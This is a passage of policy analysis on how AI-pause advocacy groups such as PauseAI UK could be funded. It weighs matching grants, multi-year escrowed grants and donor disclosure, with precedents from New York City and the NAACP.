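Matching makes a large donor's money depend on small donors' support. New York City does this for political candidates, giving as much as $8 of public money for each dollar of a small local donation. A match would also help answer the astroturfing charge, because the large donor would pay only if many other people did. But it works best for groups that already have supporters who give. If PauseAI UK kept up the pace of its 2026 appeal, a one-to-one match would bring its income to £156,000 a year, well above its running costs. The same match would have done little for the international body, which has raised much less from small donors. A match also increases the financial reward for whatever attracts small donations, including confrontation.

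A multi-year unrestricted grant makes it easier for a group to disagree with its donor. If FLI promised PauseAI three years of support, PauseAI could criticize FLI in the first year without risking its funding for the second. But a market crash could leave the donor unable to keep its promise. The NAACP planned around $100,000, then lost most of it when the stock market crashed, and AI safety donors who hold shares in AI companies could suffer similar losses. Paying the whole sum in cash at the start would solve this, but the donor would have no remedy if the group turned out to be badly run. A reasonable compromise is to put the full amount in a separate account and release it on fixed dates, stopping only for fraud, violence or other reasons written down beforehand.

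Full disclosure lets supporters judge how dependent a group is on its donors, though it doesn't make the group less dependent. US charities and 501(c)(4) groups generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so Irreplaceable's silence was probably legal, but it made the astroturfing charge hard to rebut. Some secrecy is justified. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, who could have lost their jobs or faced violence, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could refuse. A donor who fears the Trump administration may have similar concerns. The case for secrecy is strongest for ordinary members and small donors, who have little power over a campaign and little protection from reprisals. A campaign could keep their names private and still publish the name of anyone who supplies, say, more than 5 percent of its budget.
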